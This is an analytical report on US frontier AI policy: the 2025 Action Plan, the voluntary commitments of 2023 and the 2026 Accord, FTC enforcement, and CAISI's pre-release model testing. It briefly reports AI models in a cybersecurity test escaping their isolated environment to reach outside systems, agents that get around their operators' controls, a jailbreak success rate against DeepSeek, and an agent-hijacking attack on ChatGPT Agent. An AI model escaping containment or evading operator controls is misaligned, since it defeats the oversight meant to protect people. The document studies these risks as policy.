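The action plan that Trump had asked for came out in July 2025. It states policy and creates no duties for companies. According to *America's AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the plan called for the Commerce Department to keep working with frontier developers to understand national security risks, especially those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also backed research into how models work internally, how to keep them under control, and how to make them withstand attack. Federally funded institutions that work on DNA synthesis were to screen their customers more carefully, to prevent anyone from using AI to design a dangerous pathogen and then ordering its DNA.

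Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. These removals mostly affected social harms, and the severe dangers listed in Biden's order remained a federal concern. The plan did not include compulsory reporting, so the main difference for a frontier developer was that talking to the government about those dangers had become voluntary.

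Even the edits to the framework had limited effect. Arnold & Porter points out that Colorado and Texas had made compliance with the framework part of a legal defence under their AI laws, so a company could have a reason to follow it whatever the administration's policy. Companies that had promised customers to guard against the risks deleted from the framework would have to add their own rules for them.

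The limits on presidential power also apply to a president who wants fewer laws. Trump cannot excuse a company from a statute, and Arnold & Porter concludes that overriding state AI laws wholesale would take an act of Congress. Trump's Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws (White House, 2025) takes a less direct route, directing the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

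### The handover of 2021

Biden revoked many of Trump's orders when he took office in January 2021, including six on federal regulation on his first day. He left in place at least three that dealt with AI or the computing behind it. One, from February 2019, promoted AI research and technical standards. Another, from December 2020, required agencies to list their uses of AI, and they continued to publish these lists under Biden. Trump signed the third on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to make cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Biden later based the cloud provisions of his own AI order on it.

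Neither of the two earlier AI orders placed duties on developers, so companies had no reason to lobby for their repeal. Biden's 2023 order did place a duty on them, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. Two handovers are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that an AI order is most likely to survive a change of administration when it places no duties on companies and neither party campaigns on it.

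Congress had also put some of this early policy into law. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of a defence bill passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, it set up a federal AI research programme and asked NIST to develop the risk framework. BIS used the act's definition of artificial intelligence in its 2024 draft rule, and Trump used it in his 2026 security memorandum.

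### How long each instrument takes to undo

The table compares how quickly a new president can remove each instrument and what is likely to remain at a company afterward. The last column is mostly inference, because developers have not published what they built to comply.

| Instrument | Time needed to undo it | Likely trace inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | One day | None from the order itself; the company may keep what it built to comply |
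| Single mandatory survey | None, since BIS can simply not repeat it | A written account of its tests and security, and staff who know what officials ask |
| Proposed rule | The agency can drop it at any time | Some planning at most |
| Final agency rule | Usually a year or more, with public comment and often a lawsuit | Reporting staff, record-keeping and regular deadlines |
| National security memorandum | One day, though Trump waited more than 16 months | Contract terms, for companies that supply security agencies |
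| NIST framework | Months for NIST to revise it; companies can keep the old version | Internal procedures, promises to customers and legal defences |
| Policy plan | As long as it takes to write another | Little, unless agencies act on it |
| Statute | A new act of Congress, often years | Permanent compliance work and legal advice |

The time an instrument has been in force matters as much as the time it takes to undo. If a reporting duty lasts long enough for companies to build the systems it requires, they may keep reporting after it ends. Setting up a reporting system can cost a company much more than running it for a year. Once the system exists, the company has to justify only the running cost, and demand from customers or insurers who have come to expect the reports may be enough to do that.

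Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. BIS sent its survey about three months in and took comments on its draft rule until 11 October 2024, 25 days before the presidential election. A company that thought Trump might win had little reason to build a quarterly reporting system that autumn.

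## Voluntary commitments made to the White House

Three months before Biden signed his AI order, seven companies promised his White House that they would test their models, guard the weights and report what they found. These commitments did not depend on the order, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that revoking it did not undo them. In September 2026, Trump obtained a separate set of commitments from companies. Neither set carries a penalty, so their effect depends largely on whether anyone can tell when a company has broken them.

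### How a commitment differs from a contract, a consent order and a policy

It is easy to confuse a voluntary commitment with other documents that companies sign or publish:

- In a contract, each side gives something in exchange and can sue if the other fails to deliver. The government gave the companies nothing for their promises of 2023, so it would have little basis for such a suit.
- A consent order settles a case that an agency has brought against a company. The company accepts certain terms, and the agency can seek penalties if the company later breaks them.
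- A company writes its own policy, such as a safety framework, and can rewrite it alone. A commitment to the White House has one text for all its signatories. A company can stop following that text, but it can't quietly amend it.

### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to:

1. test models with internal and external red teams
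2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. help users to recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
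8. develop AI systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are much more specific than others. The third requires a company to limit access to its model weights to people who need it for their jobs. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and empowering their safety teams, which almost any company could claim to be doing.

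Several promises also matched what the companies wanted anyway. The White House text calls red-teaming "essential for building successful products" and treats unreleased weights as core intellectual property. In the model of the background threat, such safeguards may be profitable even with no prospect of a law.

Companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

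In the first round, in July, the promises about particular models applied to models more powerful overall than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the second round, in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The new wording brought in companies behind the frontier but left out any new model weaker than its maker's best.

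The companies said they intended to keep the promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No such general federal rule exists, so by their own terms the promises still stand. But the clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state or European law has replaced some of the promises. The companies also stated only an intention, so one that changed its mind in 2025 could say that it had sincerely intended in 2023 to keep the promises.

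The change of president in January 2025 did remove the administration that had asked for the promises and had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 decisions. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

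The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results by commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Mean score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | Companies that make no audio or images received full marks |
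| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
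| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the test for helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last row, on weight security, needs a correction or at least a warning because the study's figures for it are inconsistent. The summary gives a mean of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, including Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the mean to 23%. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, since it raises the total from 8 to 11 of 48 possible points. Weight security has the lowest mean either way, and the overall mean still rounds to 53%.

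For example, one weight security indicator covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", a system for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. A company earned the point if it had published evidence that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that it used this on its own AI systems, so it scored zero. OpenAI also scored zero.

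The low scores for weight security reflect how little companies disclosed much more than how poorly they protect their weights. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it catches thieves. It would be surprising if OpenAI had no way to notice an employee copying its most valuable files.

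A point is also weak evidence of good safety practice. Anthropic earned the insider-threat point for having a programme, but Wang and colleagues could not judge whether it was "robust". Four of Anthropic's 24 points came from the watermarking commitment, which it satisfied by not making audio or images. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

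It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behavior before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. Their search covered material dating back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could in principle earn a point for something it had done before signing.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better than that the commitments had more effect on that group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that is now to coordinate work on the Accord, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. That difference may also reflect practices the companies already had.

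The evidence also ends 20 days before Trump took office, so it is a useful baseline but cannot show whether companies kept their promises less faithfully under a president who had not asked for them.

### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter and has a different focus. According to Business Standard, Trump signed it with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Eleven other 2023 signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not on the new list.

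The agreement has four layers of controls, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording:

- The company keeps track of what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical dangers. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
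- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

When the companies made the promise about hacking, OpenAI had recently disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and reached outside systems, and Anthropic had reported several cases in which its Claude models did something similar.

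The Accord provides no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. There is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but those auditors work to common standards and a regulator inspects their work.

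The signatories met members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and set 31 December 2026 as the date for their internal teams and auditors. They set 31 January 2027 for minimum standards and, less firmly, for a meeting of the board committee. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that each company is also to announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December.

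Auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies set those standards themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work "as intended" even if they were designed to do very little. The reported milestones also include no date for a first audit report, so a company could meet all of them before any auditor had finished examining a model.

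The Force gives the administration some ways to press companies. Companies that signed the Accord are discussing their progress with the Force, and one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, can open cases against them as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Baker Botts, the Force is also meant to work out whether and how existing liability laws could be used to hold AI companies accountable. It held its first meeting in the last week of October.

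### The 2023 text and the Accord compared

The two documents overlap less than one might expect from their common subject.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red teams for major public releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Named dangers | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, use of tools, self-replication, harm to society | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, unintended access to technical systems |
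| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |
| Model weights | Limits on access, secure storage, detection of insider threats | No specific promise in the four layers |
| Outside scrutiny | Rewards for anyone who reports a weakness | An auditor or evaluator who works with the company |
| Watermarks | Promised for sound and images | None in the four layers |
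| Reporting | To the public | To a committee of the board |
| Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Promised | None in the four layers |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Promised | None in the four layers |
| Internal oversight | General support for safety teams | A team to check the controls and a board committee |
| Later law | Promises last until regulation replaces them | "It may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

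The Accord is stronger in two respects. It covers training, when a model can already do harm, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied to public releases. It also gives particular people the job of finding problems and making sure staff fix them.

The Accord is weaker than the 2023 text on openness, because none of its layers includes a promise to publish. Under the 2023 text, companies were to publish the results of adversarial tests, so the public could at least see whether a report existed. The Accord also omits bias and other social harms, which is consistent with the changes the AI Action Plan recommended to the NIST risk framework. The lack of anything specific on weight security is harder to explain, since both administrations treated it as a matter of national security.

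Wang and colleagues ended their study, a year before the Accord, with three recommendations for future commitments. They wanted commitments to be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company had met it. The Accord is fairly precise about goals. Whether a company has an auditor or a board committee is a yes-or-no question, and the December meeting added dates. But "robust" controls are as vague as they were in 2023, and the text does not specify what an auditor must examine.

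They also wanted commitments to suit each company's role. In 2023, companies that mostly did not develop models had to promise to protect model weights. The Accord avoids much of this problem because it has fewer signatories, though Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same four layers as OpenAI. The Biden White House had already set a better precedent in 2024, when it obtained promises on sexual images and Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they ran different platforms.

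The Accord does worst on the third recommendation, public verification. Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the December milestones do not include one. If researchers score the Accord as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 text, companies may score very well for having an auditor while outsiders cannot tell what the auditor found.

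### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could punish a broken promise

A promise with no penalty of its own can still have legal consequences if a company uses it to win customers, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

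Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that an outside auditor checks its controls, and then sells its model to banks. If it never hired an auditor, the case for deception would be fairly strong, because the statement is false and might well matter to a bank choosing between suppliers. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor who did a poor job, because "robust" has no agreed meaning. A company whose board committee fails to meet by 31 January has probably not deceived anyone, since it only said it would aim for that date.

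A company that publicises its promise will find it harder to argue that it made the promise to the president and not to consumers. After signing the Accord, Zuckerberg posted that the controls "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The FTC could treat such a statement as a representation to the public.

Privacy law offers a precedent. American companies that want to receive personal data from Europe can join a voluntary Commerce Department programme, and the FTC has brought many Section 5 cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or to follow the rules. An AI commitment would be harder to enforce this way because the privacy programme has detailed rules and a public list of members.

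Unlike Wang and colleagues, the FTC can demand internal documents. It could therefore find out whether a company with no public evidence of an insider threat programme really had none.

The FTC usually orders the company to stop the deception, often as part of a settlement, and such orders commonly last 20 years. A first violation of Section 5 does not normally bring a fine, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money. Penalties are heavier if a company breaks the order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC could therefore make a voluntary AI commitment binding on a company that broke it, and the company could face a large penalty for breaking it again.

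A company can reduce this risk by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. If the company deletes the commitment from its website and tells its customers, the FTC will find it harder to argue that the old promise still misleads them.

Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC chooses to bring a case, and its leadership changes with the president. In 2024, under Lina Khan, Biden's appointee as chair, the FTC obtained a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that punishing a developer for what others might do with a general tool stretched the agency's authority and threatened innovation, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Trump made Ferguson chair in January 2025. That July, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review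 its earlier investigations and orders for undue burdens on AI, and the FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

The change was smaller for deception cases than for others. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back cases about what AI products can do but continues to pursue false claims about them. A broken safety promise would fall into the second category. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could violate Section 5 by secretly training a model to distort its answers. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this a "fairly aggressive theory" for an administration that wanted less AI regulation.

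By the autumn, after the hacking incidents, Ferguson had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. So the FTC can use the legal theory under either party, but the targets differ. The July statement mainly concerns ideological bias in a model's answers, and a different chair might care more about unpublished safety tests. An AI company can't rely on the FTC to ignore a broken commitment, but it has little reason to expect a case over every one.

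Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation while they sought antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, and the Accord has competitors meet regularly to set standards. Joint standards for audits are unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but an agreement to delay new models might.

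### The case for and against voluntary commitments

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's analysis, points out that binding rules take time and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime. Events supported this argument, since the companies took on their commitments immediately in July 2023, while the Commerce Department's reporting rule was still a draft when Trump revoked the order it was based on. The Accord's signatories have about three months after signing to appoint an auditor, which is faster than Congress has moved on any frontier safety bill.

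However, companies may make promises quickly because the promises ask for little beyond what they were already willing to do. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that a company under a weak threat of legislation will still sign an agreement but promise less. A quick agreement is more valuable when it includes a safeguard that at least one signatory did not already have. The Accord's promise of outside auditors may add such a safeguard, but a company that already pays an evaluator could meet that promise by renaming the arrangement.

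Supporters of voluntary commitments also value their flexibility. The 2023 text describes model testing as an "open area of scientific inquiry", and a law that fixed one test then would probably have been out of date by 2026. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use one approach in several countries. But a promise flexible enough to fit every method is also hard to break. A law could address this by requiring companies to test their models and letting an agency update the tests, though the tests would then depend partly on who was president.

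Voluntary commitments can also help lead to law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the 2023 promises "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). There is some evidence that they shaped what followed. The red-teaming commitment named biological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication, and three months later Biden's order made companies report test results on a very similar list.

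But three years later there was still no federal statute, and voluntary commitments can also take the place of a law. The Senate bill that opponents blocked on the day of the signing was unlikely to pass anyway, but a senator who opposed it could argue that the Accord made it unnecessary. It was harder to use the 2023 text to argue against legislation, because it called for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

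The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each showed public evidence for at least two-thirds of the indicators, but nobody knows how many they would have met without the 2023 commitments. Critics think the technology industry's record already shows that self-regulation does not work. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure". If she means that promises have not been shown to work, she is right about the 2023 commitments, but the scores do not prove that the commitments failed.

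Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing, much as membership of the chemical industry's programme may have made bad companies look like good ones. But a published promise also gives outsiders something to measure. Without the 2023 text, Wang and colleagues would have had no agreed list for scoring 16 companies. This argument is weaker for the Accord, because its signatories have promised to report to their own boards.

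Finally, any company can withdraw. The Associated Press noted in Fortune (2023) that the 2023 commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable, and neither does the Accord. Withdrawing publicly would still hurt a company politically, at least in the coming months. A company that misses the December deadline will have to explain itself to the new Congress, which meets a few days later.

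## Government testing of models by agreement

Testing agreements let officials check what a company's models can do, whereas with a promise to the White House they mostly have to take the company's word. The company gives a government body access to a model, usually before release, and the body reports what it finds but has no power to block the release. In the United States this body has mainly been CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute.

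### What happens in a test

CAISI's parent body described the arrangement when it announced three new agreements in May 2026. Going by NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and the tests that the institute published in 2024, a test runs roughly like this:

1. The company gives CAISI access to a new model before the public gets it. Companies often supply a version with its protections reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who had got past them.
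2. Evaluators set the model tasks that bear on national security, such as breaking into a practice computer system or answering questions about dangerous biology. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings.
3. CAISI shares its findings with the company, which decides whether to change anything.
4. The company releases the model when it chooses, and CAISI may test it again afterwards.
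5. CAISI may publish a report, but NIST's description of the agreements does not promise one.

In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The American team's tests included 40 publicly available hacking exercises, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model in the comparison solved 35%. Results like this help officials see how quickly a skill is improving, but they don't establish whether a model is safe to release, because the institute had set no score above which a company should hold a model back.

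The clearest public example of a test that improved a safeguard came in 2025, after the change of administration. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known trick for hijacking AI agents could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. Any company would want to fix a flaw that endangers its customers, so this example does not show how companies respond to a finding that would delay a release.

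### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, removing the word "safety". In autumn 2026, after Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", the same unit was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

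The unit's mission changed along with its name in 2025. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In March of that year, Wired had already reported that NIST had removed AI safety and fairness from the goals it set for the institute's outside research partners and added reducing ideological bias.

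The unit's work changed less than its mission:

| | US AI Safety Institute, end of 2024 | CAISI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with announced agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Known subjects of tests | Cyber, biology, software and AI development, strength of safeguards | Cyber, biology, chemistry, strength of safeguards, Chinese models |
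| Reports on tested models | Published for two models | Paused since June 2026 |
| Annual budget | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Leadership | A director of its own | The head of NIST, as acting director |

CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Without the old and new texts, outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave up or gained anything. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not break that total down by year or company, so the total is weak evidence on whether testing sped up or slowed down after Trump took office.

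In September 2025 CAISI published a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Under Biden, the institute had also tested how well refusals hold up, but the choice of target reflected the new interest in competition with China. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent, because anyone can download the models' weights.

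Other work continued after the institute was renamed. In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the partnership's first product came out in October 2026. The product, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Refusing every such question would make a model useless to chemists, so that result alone does not prove that the safeguards failed. More worryingly, Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk as high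 and the benefit as low.

The unit's leadership and openness have changed much more than the subjects it covers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The unit gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress allowed the institute the same amount for 2024, when it had agreements with only two companies.

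Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new AI order. The Journal's unnamed sources expected testing to continue. The public reports had not resumed by early November, when the Associated Press wrote that members of Congress had been asking why since August. So customers and state officials can't use CAISI's findings to check what a company claims in a system card.

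CAISI still publishes guidance. In October, it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for handling AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarizes the practices, which include notifying the government and confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work.

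### The executive order of June 2026

The administration became much more interested in testing in the spring of 2026. The main reason seems to have been Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first released only to selected organisations so that they could look for weaknesses in software. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" in the White House's approach. That is a fair description of the change in the White House's statements, but CAISI had kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic throughout.

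Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had called off an earlier signing, and the final text gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in a May draft.

Trump's order applies to "covered frontier models", which are models that pass the NSA's classified threshold for cyber capabilities. A company could work out whether it was over the public threshold in Biden's order, but under Trump's order it has to ask the government.

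According to the text in the Federal Register, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, notes that the public usually gets a model only after the partners, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days. If the partners had a model for six weeks, for example, the public could wait about ten weeks.

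The partners matter because the order is mainly about defending other people's computers. It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, also voluntary, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers use a similar model to find them. This aim differs from checking whether the model itself behaves as its developer intends.

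The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the lead on the framework. Commerce, through the head of NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. However, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI plays a role in the testing framework.

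The order also rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This gives companies only limited protection, because officials keep the powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### The framework and the companies that joined

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the framework. A White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The framework itself is not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but the White House has not published it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent in edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants,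 Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026).

On 4 August, White House staff went over the finished text with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that weren't invited still did not know what it contained. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. The meetings also touched on open models, which are hard to fit into any system of early access because a developer that has put a model's weights online can't limit the model to trusted partners or take it back.

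It is hard to establish which companies have joined. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part in the process. But the White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company can also attend a meeting without agreeing to submit anything. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

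Only one submission is publicly known, though other companies may have submitted models quietly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". He did not say what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The evidence so far suggests that the framework is in use, but not that it has made any model safer.

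It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and hackers could use a list of dangerous hacking tasks. It is harder to see why the rules on who takes part, who decides and how long a review lasts should also be secret. Publishing them might help companies outside the process prepare for it. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies decide that a model is a security risk, by what standards, and what a company can do if it disagrees. Officials could answer all of these questions without revealing a test.

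### Whether a shared interest in security protects testing

The unit has survived the end of the order that led to it, a change of president and two name changes. A common explanation is that both parties accept its security purpose. They disagree about bias and misinformation, but neither wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a nerve agent. There is some other evidence for this explanation. Officials under both Biden and Trump had models tested for whether they could help with biological weapons and hacking, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote a bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill in June 2026.

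However, this is a single change of administration, and other explanations fit it about as well. CAISI costs very little, so closing it would save little money. Companies also like CAISI, which gives them free advice from people with access to classified information, and OpenAI called in June 2026 for it to be strengthened. In terms of the earlier model, testing may survive because companies gain more from it than they lose, whatever the parties think. Neither explanation accounts for the rapid expansion in May 2026, when the parties' views had not suddenly changed but officials had seen from Mythos what the newest models could do.

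Testing also survived partly because it now covers less. The June order defines covered frontier models only by their skill in cyber operations. A general model good enough at biology to worry officials will probably also be good at hacking, so the framework may cover most such models. But it could easily miss a specialised model trained on DNA sequences, for which Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold. Critics cited by the AI Now Institute think the framework leaves out many core AI safety concerns, though they are judging it from leaks.

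CAISI's own work covers more risks than the framework does. DualChem deals with chemistry, and the October guidance deals with agents that escape their operators' control, one of the dangers named in Biden's order. Social risks are the ones that have most clearly been dropped, as in the AI Action Plan and the Accord.

The other weakness is that testing depends on the company's consent. The company decides which model to submit, when, and whether to remove the protections first. It can refuse the next test if it disliked the last one. Consent will be hardest to get when it matters most, because a company with a competitor a few weeks behind has a strong reason to skip a 30-day review. A company can reduce the delay by running its own final checks during the same month.

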